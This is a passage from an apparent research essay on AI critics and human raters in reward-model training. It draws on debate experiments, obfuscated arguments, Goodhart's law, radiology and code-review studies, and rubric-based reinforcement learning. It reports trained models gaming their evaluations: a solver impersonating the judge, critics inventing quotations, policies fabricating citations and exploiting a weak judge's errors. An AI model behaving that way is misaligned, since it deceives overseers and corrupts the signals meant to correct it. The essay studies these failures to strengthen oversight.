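In the two-turn version, Alice gives an answer and Bob replies. Alice can be sure of winning only if no possible reply would turn the judge against her answer, so she has to avoid every serious flaw, even though the judge sees only one critique.

The argument implies that showing raters only one critique at a time can be enough to surface the hidden flaws. A critic that always picks the most damaging flaw would first name the wrong unit in the dosing guide. Once the policy had fixed the unit, the critic would name the edge case, and after that the missing citation. The penalty would shrink with each fix, and a flaw would stay hidden only while a worse one remained.

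Whether hidden flaws surface depends partly on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim and treat as an empirical question. It also depends on the critic's incentives. In a debate, Bob gets a higher reward when the judge turns against Alice's answer, so he has a reason to look for its most damaging flaw. The critics described earlier learned from people's judgments of how good a critique was, and people can rate a correct remark about spelling highly.

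Some bad answers have no decisive flaw. Irving and colleagues admit that one rebuttal may not settle an argument that combines many pieces of weak evidence. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was overstated. Similarly, if an answer has twenty small flaws and the critic names only one, the judge will rightly say that it doesn't matter much.

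Google DeepMind has since tried training of this kind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style math problems and used a weaker model as the judge. In the debate version, the same model also played the critic. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic got the remainder.

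Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones because the solver learned to exploit its mistakes. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on whether the answer was correct reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correctness.

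The critic in this experiment had a limit of at most 150 words. Like a small count cap, that forces it to choose, and the result is encouraging for the idea that a few well-chosen objections can support training. But some of the details are less encouraging for a list of critiques:

- In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge tended to find persuasive.
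- Runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs with no critic. The critic had to train alongside the solver.
- Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, and to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.
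- When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver write a rebuttal made up for much of the damage.

A critic that never concedes pads its output with quibbles. This does little harm in a debate, because the critic has a strong incentive to drop a quibble when it can find a better objection, and Kenton and colleagues report that quibbles rarely won most of the judge's votes. In a ranked list, however, a quibble can stay above a serious flaw as long as it has the higher score.

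Each math solution was either right or wrong, so the judge also never faced the main difficulty, which is weighing a visible minor flaw against a hidden major one. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks where nobody can check the answer. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made the solver more accurate but taught the critic to win with spurious critiques.

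### Flaws that no critique can locate

A hidden flaw can surface, or be exposed in a debate, only if someone can point to it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find, which Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument.

The debater starts from a false answer and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends both the claim and the argument in the same way. After many rounds, the error is somewhere in a large argument in which almost every step is correct.

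Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. To deny that these factors exist, a dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and makes two separate claims, that no prime factor is below X and that none is above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which without finding a factor. In practice a judge might notice that something is wrong, and Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart from honest ones.

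The honest debater can still object that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can make the same objection to a long argument that is entirely correct. A judge who accepts this objection will reject good arguments along with bad ones.

A flaw that the critic can't locate is a bigger problem for a list of critiques than one it ranks low. Suppose the dosing guide reaches its recommendation through a hundred steps, one of which is wrong, and the critic can tell that the final dose is too high but not why. If it comments on three steps at random, it has a 3% chance of including the wrong one. Fixing the nitpicks doesn't change that. If thirty of the steps were wrong, three random picks would include at least one of them about 66% of the time. Barnes and Christiano draw a similar conclusion about debate in general. Without a reliable way to locate errors, they argue, judges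 can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or would still hold despite a few mistakes.

The format of the critiques also affects whether hidden flaws surface. OpenAI's critic had to attach every comment to a passage of code, so it could not simply say that the overall result looked wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that the second debater estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be right, instead of finding the error. In a simple case where one of *q* parts is wrong, the second debater can give each part a 1/*q* chance of being the wrong one. With 100 parts, each would look 99% likely to be right, but the argument as a whole would not. A critic could report a similar estimate alongside its critiques, though raters would need a reason to trust it.

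### When a missing penalty becomes a reward

A flaw that isn't penalized doesn't necessarily become more common. If spelling errors and unit errors are unrelated, the policy's spelling improves and it still gets units wrong as often as before. The danger is greater when avoiding a visible flaw makes a hidden one more likely.

For example, the policy can respond to a critique about a missing citation by finding a real source or by inventing one. An invented citation is more harmful than a missing one, but a critique that exposes it may well rank lower, because confirming that a source doesn't exist takes more work than noticing that a citation is missing.

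Suppose a missing citation lowers an answer's quality by 1 point and is shown to raters 90% of the time, while an invented one lowers it by 3 points and is shown 6% of the time. If raters deduct points only for the flaws they see, inventing a source reduces the policy's expected penalty from 0.9 to 0.18. Its expected rating rises by about 0.7 although the answer is 2 points worse, so training would reinforce inventing sources.

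Fixing the policy's other flaws can reverse this preference, because raters then see the invented citation more often. If they see it 42% of the time, the expected penalty is 1.27, and the policy does better by leaving the citation out. The preference changes when raters see the citation 30% of the time, which corresponds to an average of about 3.6 higher-ranked critiques.

In many real cases, avoiding the visible flaw creates the hidden one only with some probability *q*. For example, a policy that shortens its answers to avoid complaints about wordiness will only sometimes cut an important warning. The change does harm on balance if *q* is above one third. At a display probability of 42%, ratings still favor the change for any *q* up to 0.71, so a partial recovery stops the changes most likely to create the hidden flaw but continues to reward many harmful ones. At 92% the limit is 0.33,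 almost exactly the point where the change starts to do harm.

Visible and hidden qualities can compete for effort even if no single edit trades one for the other. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers. The agent has partly absorbed the real goal, so it responds to both that goal and the evaluation. Wang and Huang prove that this agent puts less effort into the uncovered qualities than would be best. As they acknowledge, this is a case of a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about employees who neglect whatever their employer doesn't measure.

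The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. Suppose an agent divides a fixed amount of effort between two equally important qualities, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Suppose also that the agent's behavior is 80% due to the evaluation and 20% due to the real goal. If the evaluation ignores one quality completely, that quality gets about 4% of the effort instead of half. If we instead set the evaluation's weight on that quality to the probability that raters see its flaws, its share of the effort is 6% when that probability is 6%, 22% at 42%, and 47% at 92%. For a language model, the limit might be on the length of the answer or the amount of reasoning before it.

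### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, a person wants more of every attribute of the world, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a fixed proxy, a stand-in goal that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes the proxy.

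The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy does cover, so the process would not have settled.

That need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is a disaster. Roughly, every large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under those conditions, the person's well-being ends up below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

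One example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement and no attribute can go below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero, which lowers the total to 14.1.

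A score threshold comes close to this setting. If critiques of some type of flaw always score below the cutoff, avoiding that flaw is an attribute the proxy leaves out. The first theorem describes what prolonged training would do when avoiding the flaw competes with visible qualities for length or effort. It doesn't apply to flaws such as spelling and unit errors, where there is no such competition.

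A count cap breaks two of the theorem's assumptions. The set of covered attributes isn't fixed, because it depends on which other flaws the answer has. The theorem also requires the proxy to rise whenever a covered attribute improves, but a rating under a cap can fall when the policy corrects a displayed flaw. Without filler, only an answer free of every flaw the critic can find gets a perfect rating. The theorem's bleak endpoint therefore doesn't follow, although it's uncertain whether training leads to such answers.

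Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study what happens when the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the safest choice is then to switch it off at once. It does help if the robot wastes nothing. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained per unit of the limited resource. If the proxy covers the attributes that are currently most sensitive, any small improvement in the proxy is also a real improvement. By updating the proxy often enough, relative to how fast the world changes, the person can keep making progress until the attributes at the top of the ranking are equally sensitive.

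This is the closest the theory comes to supporting the surfacing reply, and it makes two of the reply's conditions more precise. The list has to show what matters most at each stage, and ranking by harm meets this condition much better than ranking by confidence or salience. Developers also have to collect fresh ratings before the policy has changed much.

However, the robot in this model pursues only the current proxy and doesn't influence the next one. A policy trained under a cap does influence which critiques raters see. It can leave three nitpicks in its answers to keep the serious flaw off the list permanently, and it can get higher ratings as a result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their guarantee requires the robot not to hinder the person's ability to adjust the proxy. When critiques are capped and poorly ranked, ordinary training can violate that requirement even if the policy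 doesn't plan to.

### Which Goodhart effects are at work?

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish. All four can occur here, to different extents.

The causal mechanism, in which a measure correlates with the goal without causing it, probably matters most. In ordinary writing, an author who spells carefully has often checked the figures too, so a clean display is a reasonable sign of a good answer. But training rewards the clean display directly, so it can remove the spelling mistakes without making the policy check the figures.

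The regressional mechanism arises because ratings measure quality imperfectly. An unusually high rating is due partly to the answer's quality and partly to the luck of having its worst flaws fall below the cutoff, where raters don't see them. Selecting for high ratings therefore selects for hidden flaws as well as for quality.

In the extremal mechanism, the measure relates to the goal differently at extreme values than at ordinary ones. A threshold is an example, because ratings stop distinguishing between answers once the visible flaws are gone. The reply at the start of this section in effect assumes the opposite for a cap, that ratings become more informative as flaws are fixed. The Poisson figures support this assumption when there is no filler.

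The adversarial mechanism involves someone who deliberately games the measure, which a policy that stumbles on useful nitpicks isn't doing. But trained models can go further. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the solver learned to insert text impersonating the judge, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a measure becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Most of its results assume that the gap between measure and goal is independent of the goal, and which form applies then depends on how often very large gaps occur. But when raters see only the top-ranked critiques, the gap is the harm they didn't see, so a larger gap generally means a worse answer. *The Strong, Weak and Benign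 Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and constructs a case in which large gaps occur with low values of the goal. In that case, increasing the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

Their distributions aren't meant to describe ratings, but the same distinction applies here. If hidden flaws are unrelated to visible ones, training on ratings from raters who see only the top-ranked critiques improves the answers at first, then stops helping. If the policy avoids visible flaws by creating hidden ones, as with the invented citation, further training makes the answers worse while their ratings keep rising.

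## Do raters notice flaws they are not shown, and what does a longer list cost?

Most of the calculations so far assume that raters never find a hidden flaw unaided, so *u* is zero. Experiments with people give higher values, and the difference can change what training teaches. In the citation example, when *u* is zero, the policy scores about 0.7 points more for inventing a source than for leaving the citation out. If raters are equally likely to find either flaw unaided, this advantage shrinks as *u* rises and disappears at about 26%.

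Raters who have a list may also search less than raters who don't, so an estimate of *u* from people working without a list could be too optimistic.

### How many flaws do raters find on their own?

Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to write as many critiques as they could think of for summaries of long passages. Some summaries came from the same model as the critic, some from a person doing the task honestly, and some from the same person trying to mislead. For each misleading summary, the writer added a hard-to-detect flaw and wrote a critique exposing it. The writers later checked whether other labelers had found these flaws.

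Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without a critic and 45% of the time with the critic's list, each with a standard error of about five points. Even with no list to distract them, labelers barely passed the break-even point for the invented citation, although these flaws were deliberately harder than average.

The list also lowered the ratings labelers gave to summaries written by the model, from an average of 5.6 out of 7 to 4.9. Labelers found something wrong 54% of the time without the list and 78% of the time with it.

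For code, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if reporting it in a code review. One program was supposed to create separate empty lists, but in the edited version every entry pointed to the same list, so a change to one changed them all. The contractors had access to a critic model and had to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.

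Other contractors who reviewed the edited programs unaided caught far fewer of these bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to people writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. They also used a second set of programs containing mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself. Those bugs are natural but easy, since a rater had already caught them, and the planted ones are unnaturally hard, so neither set gives the value of *u* for ordinary answers.

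McAleese and colleagues tested this more directly on real training data. They had CriticGPT write one critique of each answer in a large set of ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. When a critique reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers.

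That suggests that unaided raters missed many serious flaws in the data used to train ChatGPT. But the gap may be smaller than it looks, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. If the critic reported problems in half the answers, the comparable figure would be 12%. Some reviewers may also have accepted incorrect critiques.

### Do people search less when they have a list?

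We can't tell from the 45% in the summary experiment how often labelers found flaws the list left out, because it includes flaws they found by reading the list. Labelers would reach 45% if the list described the planted flaw 25% of the time and they found the remaining flaws as often as before. They would also reach it if the list described the flaw 39% of the time and they found only 10% of the rest.

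Labelers who saw the list reported about 50% more critiques in total than unassisted labelers did. The number they took from the list was about equal to everything the unassisted labelers found, so they wrote roughly half as many of their own. They may have searched less, or the list may have covered what they would have written anyway.

McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review prefilled with the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their finished reviews were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than the critic's own. If contractors had regularly found serious bugs that the critic missed, their reviews should have been more comprehensive than the critic's.

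For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 issues in twelve small programs and had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, carry out 72 reviews. The developers started a third of the reviews with no list, a third with a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4) that listed only some of the issues, and a third with a list of all the planted issues, which the researchers presented as the output of an AI tool.

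ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from these reviews finished with a median of 50%, the same as developers who started without one. If the first group kept every planted issue that ChatGPT had listed, they found only about 8 of every 58 issues it had missed, so *u* was roughly one in seven with the list, compared with one in two without it.

This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median. It also probably overstates the effect of having a list, since the issues that ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too. In one of them, the program converted numbers to base 8 when it was supposed to use base 16, which a careful reader could have caught but might easily have missed.

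The developers who started from ChatGPT's list still looked for other issues. Their final reviews contained 11.8 issues on average, including 7.1 from ChatGPT and nearly five of their own. But they mostly looked at the parts of the code the list mentioned. Together, their reviews commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for the reviews that started from nothing.

This clustering matters if developers plan to catch hidden flaws by collecting several ratings of each answer. If three raters search independently and each has a 27% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 61%. If all three get the same list and look in the same places, the second and third raters add much less.

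The same drop could reverse the incentive in the citation example. The policy does very slightly better by leaving the citation out when *u* is 27%, but it gains about 0.3 points by inventing one when *u* is 14%.

### When the computer misses the cancer

The closest test of whether an incomplete list is worse than none comes from breast screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas of a mammogram that may contain a cancer, and a human reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues selected a set of 60 cases in which 30 were cancers, and the program had missed an unusually high proportion of them. Twenty readers saw the films with the program's marks, and 19 others saw the same films without the marks.

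| Type of case | Number of cases | Correct decisions with the aid | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks at all | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

When the program left a cancer unmarked, readers who used the program recalled the patient less than half as often as readers who didn't. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have paid less attention to films without marks, or may have noticed something suspicious but taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless.

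The second and third rows correspond loosely to the two kinds of cutoff. Under a count cap, the display is usually full, so a rater who misses the serious flaw still has other complaints to read, like a reader whose film is marked in the wrong places. A score threshold can leave the display empty, which seems to reassure people more. The loss was 25 points with no marks and 13 with misplaced marks, although the unmarked cancers were also harder to see.

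Part of the gap probably comes from differences between the two groups of readers rather than from the missing marks. Alberdi and colleagues ran the second study only after the first had given surprising results, so they couldn't assign readers to the groups at random. The readers with the program did nine points worse even on cancers it had marked correctly (not a significant difference). They also recalled fewer healthy women, so they may simply have been less willing to recall women in general. Subtracting those nine points from the 25-point gap leaves 16. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without them, the figures for unmarked cancers are 33% with the program and 54% without, still a significant difference.

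All the readers who used the program knew it from an earlier trial, in which it had caught about 70% of cancers. Nobody told them it would do worse this time, and in a later questionnaire several said it had missed no more than before. A rater who has learned to trust a critic on ordinary answers could be in a similar position when the policy starts to produce flaws that the critic ranks low.

These results make it possible to estimate how often a flaw must appear on the list for the list to help against that flaw. If *u₀* is the chance that a rater finds it with no list and *u₁* the chance when the list leaves it out, the list helps only if the display probability is above

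*(u₀ − u₁) / (1 − u₁)*

assuming that raters accept every true critique they see. With 46% and 21%, the minimum is 32%. With the figures from code review, 50% and 14%, it is 42%. A serious flaw that appears on the display only 6% of the time would then get a smaller penalty than if raters had no critic at all, even though the list makes them better at catching flaws near the top.

Coverage seems to matter, though not consistently across studies. In the study by Alberdi and colleagues, the program marked a third of the cancers, and readers caught fewer cancers overall with it (52%) than without it (68%). ChatGPT listed 42% of the planted code issues and made no difference. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a program marked 16 of 31 cancers (about 52%), and the share that 19 radiologists identified rose from 32.2% to 42.1% with its help. But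 in the earlier trial, where coverage was about 70%, the aid had no significant effect on average.

Asking people to judge the case before they see the list might keep the list from weakening their own search. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires this order for digital mammograms, and Tufano and colleagues suggest it for code reviews. However, the readers in the mammogram experiment were also told to do this and still missed more of the unmarked cancers. They recorded their only decision after seeing the marks, so they were free to revise their first impression.

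### Wrong advice and the form it takes

A critique gives the rater both information and a conclusion, and experiments by Jain and colleagues help to separate their effects. They tested nine kinds of AI assistance on the 280 sentences for which their fact-checking model was least confident. The model's verdicts were right about 60% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people working alone. Some raters saw only the AI's search results, some also saw the quotations it had selected as evidence, and others saw various combinations of its evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. One group saw an argument for each of the two possible verdicts.

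Only the search results with selected quotations significantly improved raters' overall accuracy, to 73.3%. They raised accuracy by eight points when the AI's unseen verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, reaching 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. The opposing arguments had no significant effect whether the AI was right or wrong.

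A critic's list is usually more like the reasoning and the verdict than the bare evidence. Wrongly calling a sentence accurate is like leaving a flaw off the list, and wrongly calling it inaccurate is like adding a spurious critique. The analysis counts both as wrong verdicts, so we can't tell from it which misled people more.

In a later round, when many of the raters had more practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the hard sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence now made people significantly less accurate than they were without assistance. AI laboratories often use experienced raters, so a list may help them less than the early experiments suggest and reduce their accuracy more when it is wrong. However, these raters checked single sentences, which is a much narrower task than rating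 a long answer, and they didn't have to choose among many possible flaws.

### How much do extra critiques cost?

Time turns out to be a small part of the cost, at least for short lists. Early in their project, Saunders and colleagues compared labelers who got no critiques, four critiques and eight critiques:

| Critiques provided | Critiques that labelers reported | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
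| None | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| Four | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| Eight | 1.31 | 6.26 |

The first four critiques added 0.32 to the number of flaws raters reported and the next four added 0.25, so the benefit had barely begun to level off. Raters took no longer with eight critiques than with none. The short list held four sampled critiques rather than the best four of eight, so this comparison doesn't quite test a cutoff. With good ranking, the second four would presumably add less. Still, the result fits the group's other finding that people who judged eight critiques of each answer chose better answers than people who judged only the top-scoring critique.

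Reporting more critiques is useful only if they are correct. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted labelers to be valid, and 73% of those from unassisted labelers. With assistance, valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. So the list added roughly one invalid critique for every two valid ones.

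Much of the benefit came from the planted flaws. Valid critiques that the paper counts as new, apparently those about something other than the planted flaw, rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, and the margins of error are about as large as that difference. Overall, labelers reported more major and critical flaws, but the largest increase was in minor ones.

Comparisons, which reward models usually learn from, were harder to improve. Saunders and colleagues first gave critiques to people who were choosing between answers, and treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the correct choice. Human-written critiques made individual raters significantly more accurate, but the gains from model-written critiques were small and could have been chance. The model dates from 2022, so the result is weak evidence about current critics, but it is a reason not to assume that a longer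 list of reported flaws produces better training data.

McAleese and colleagues found the same conflict between coverage and accuracy with a stronger critic. Longer reviews were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented problem. Contractors who edited the critic's reviews removed some of the bad comments. The edited reviews contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than the critic's own, but more than reviews by people working alone.

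When Tufano and colleagues gave developers a correct list of all the planted issues, the developers usually reported every one, which is encouraging for showing raters everything. But they were no more confident in their reviews, and they saved no time because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. This list was also short, averaging four issues with no padding. ChatGPT's list averaged 8.8, and developers kept most of it, although two independent developers rated its additional issues as less severe than the planted ones (1.6 against 2.2 on a three-point scale).

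Mammography shows what happens when most of the items on a list are wrong. The program in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked 82% of the healthy ones. Radiologists who used it found more cancers, but they also recalled 23.9% of healthy women instead of 16.9%. The sample had one cancer for every three healthy cases, and they made about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer found. If only one case in a hundred were a cancer, the same rates would lead to about 70 extra false recalls for each extra cancer found. Similarly, a critic that works well when answers are full of serious flaws could do mostly harm once the policy improves and such flaws become rare.

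People can cope with many false marks if they learn to dismiss them. In one study described in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks a detection program made on mammograms. They found 19.5% more cancers with the program, while recalls rose only from 6.5% to 7.7% of women. Larger studies were less favorable. Patient Care Online's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes* reports an analysis of more than 429,000 mammograms, in which clinics that introduced such programs had more false alarms and 20% more biopsies. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* cites several studies that found no improvement in accuracy. Most of these programs are two decades old, so the studies are evidence about how people handle a long, unreliable list, not about how well today's software detects cancer.

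Recent figures from code review suggest that modern lists are much cleaner but still contain plenty that people ignore. Trębacz and colleagues report that engineers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments. The figure is 46% for code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. An ignored comment may still be correct, since an engineer may agree with it but not think it worth fixing. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a study of 4,335 proposed code changes at a company. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and changes took longer on average to close.

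None of these lists was very long. A critic that samples dozens of critiques could give raters far more to read than eight or nine items, and the summary experiment doesn't show that times would stay flat for lists that long.

### A false critique shown or a true one lost

Developers are likely to notice false critiques, because raters see them and complain. They won't notice a true critique that the cutoff removed unless they look for it. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, points out that this makes a selective reviewer look better than it is. Suppose a critic writes ten critiques, six of them true, and a filter removes three false ones and two true ones. Precision, the share of displayed critiques that are true, rises from 60% to 80%, but that figure doesn't show that two true critiques were lost.

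Kwon quotes the instructions of a commercial code-review tool, which give the same argument, that a wrong comment wastes a few seconds of the reader's time while deleting a correct one "silently destroys a real finding". The paper is more useful for this argument than for its data, because Kwon compared several review setups on only eight test programs and found no statistically significant differences between them after accounting for repeated runs on the same program.

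"A few seconds" is also too optimistic for training. A rater who wrongly accepts a false critique lowers the score of a good answer, and the reward model learns from that score. Suppose a critique is true with probability *p*, and that raters accept it with probability *a* if it is false and always if it is true. Showing it produces a correct penalty that the rater would otherwise have missed with probability *p(1 − u)*, and a mistaken one with probability *(1 − p)a*. If both penalties are the same size and matter equally, showing the critique improves the ratings when

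*p > a / (a + 1 − u)*

With *u* at 20%, raters who accept only 5% of false critiques should see any critique with at least a 6% chance of being true. That minimum rises to 27% if they accept 30% of false critiques, and to 56% if they accept all of them. The best length for a list therefore depends heavily on how well raters reject false critiques. The experiments with summaries don't give a value for *a*, because they counted false critiques among those labelers reported, not among those the critic offered.

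The possible security hole had a 15% chance of being real and wasn't worth a busy engineer's time. By this rule, it would be worth showing to raters for training if they would accept fewer than about 14% of false claims like it. This calculation ignores the 25 minutes it takes to check the claim, which a laboratory might spend on a small sample of answers but not on every rating.

Counting accepted false critiques and missed flaws as equally bad is also questionable. If raters accept false critiques at random, the mistaken penalties fall on all kinds of answers and partly average out over many ratings. But if the ranking always hides the same kind of flaw, collecting more ratings doesn't restore the penalty for it. False critiques can also be systematic. If a critic keeps making the same convincing false claim, the policy would learn to avoid something harmless, and more ratings would reinforce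 that.

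## What happens when models are trained against an incomplete list?

To test directly whether cutting the list harms training, researchers could train several policies and change only how much of the list raters see. McAleese and colleagues considered a nearly identical experiment but judged it too expensive. Suppose each policy needed 10,000 ratings, and each rating took the fifty minutes that contractors typically spent on a review. Testing all four settings of their critic would then take more than 33,000 hours of skilled work. Even a simpler comparison of policies trained with and without a critic's help was too expensive for them.

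No published experiment appears to have filled this gap since. *EnGRICH* trains reward models on the same 60,000 preference labels while varying how many training examples come with a human critique, from none to 12,000. More critiques gave a better reward model, but nobody judged an answer from a shorter or longer list of critiques. Kenton and colleagues did train with and without a limit on how much the critic could write, but the unlimited critic mostly used the extra words to persuade the judge.

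The remaining evidence is indirect. Some comes from choosing among finished answers without any training, and the rest comes from training models against incomplete rubrics or software tests.

### Choosing answers by their critiques

Saunders and colleagues used people's judgments of critiques to choose between answers, so that they could find out how well critiques would work as a training signal without doing the training. In one version, they used a single critique of each answer and varied the number of answers to choose from. Keeping the best of several answers is a mild form of optimization that gets stronger with more answers.

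The best of four answers was consistently better than the best of two. The best of eight may have been worse than the best of four, but the data were noisy. Larger models gained no more from this selection than smaller ones.

Flaws that the critic misses could produce this pattern. Suppose half the answers have a severe flaw that does 2 points of harm and that the critic finds. Another 40% have only a trivial flaw, which the critic also finds. The other 10% get no valid critique, but many of them contain a serious flaw that the critic missed, so they do 1.5 points of harm on average. The table shows what happens if we always keep the answer with the mildest critique.

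| Answers to choose from | Average harm of the chosen answer | Chance that it drew no valid critique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 34% |
| 8 | 0.86 | 57% |

Choosing among a few answers helps because it avoids severe flaws that the critic can detect. As the number of answers grows, the choice increasingly favors those with flaws the critic misses. This may explain the drop in the experiment, but chance could also explain it.

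Another experiment by Saunders and colleagues is more favorable to short lists. When they asked the model to revise its answers, revisions that responded to a critique seemed to beat revisions written without one, but only if the critique was the highest-scoring of several. So one well-ranked critique can be enough to improve an answer. However, writing several revisions without critiques and keeping the best may have worked even better. A single revision also involves far less optimization than training does.

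### Training on rubrics

A rubric is also a list that can leave things out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of training models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Reward hacking means getting a higher reward without doing the intended task better.

For each criterion, a judge model decides whether it holds for the answer. Desirable features have positive weights and undesirable ones negative weights. The reward is

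*(weights of desirable features present + sizes of the weights of undesirable features absent) / total size of all weights*

so it always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the rubric for the dosing guide gives 5 points for a table of doses by body weight, 3 for a list of side effects, 2 for advice to consult a doctor, and −2 for an invented source. An answer with the table and the advice, but no side effects and no invented source, scores (5 + 2 + 2) / 12 = 0.75. Adding the side effects raises the score to 1. A wrong unit in the table changes nothing, because no criterion mentions units.

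Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four times. In each of two subjects, they did one run with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then evaluated the trained models' answers.

To find the judge's mistakes, the researchers had the panel apply the same rubric to the same answers as the judge, so that any difference in score came from the judging. To find what the rubric had left out, they had the panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it.

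The weak judge made many mistakes, and the policy learned to exploit them. Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria the policy had just begun to earn credit for. The share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277.

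With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward, and the HealthBench score reached 0.316. Some of those rejections may not be mistakes. In a separate check against human experts, the strong judge was about as accurate as the members of the panel.

The judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a statement that was on topic but didn't make the specific point required. Human raters could make similar mistakes when checking whether an answer still has the flaw a critique describes.

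### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

Better judging didn't solve the second problem. On 500 medical prompts, the panel preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answers 78.4% of the time. They also rated particular qualities on a scale from 1 to 7:

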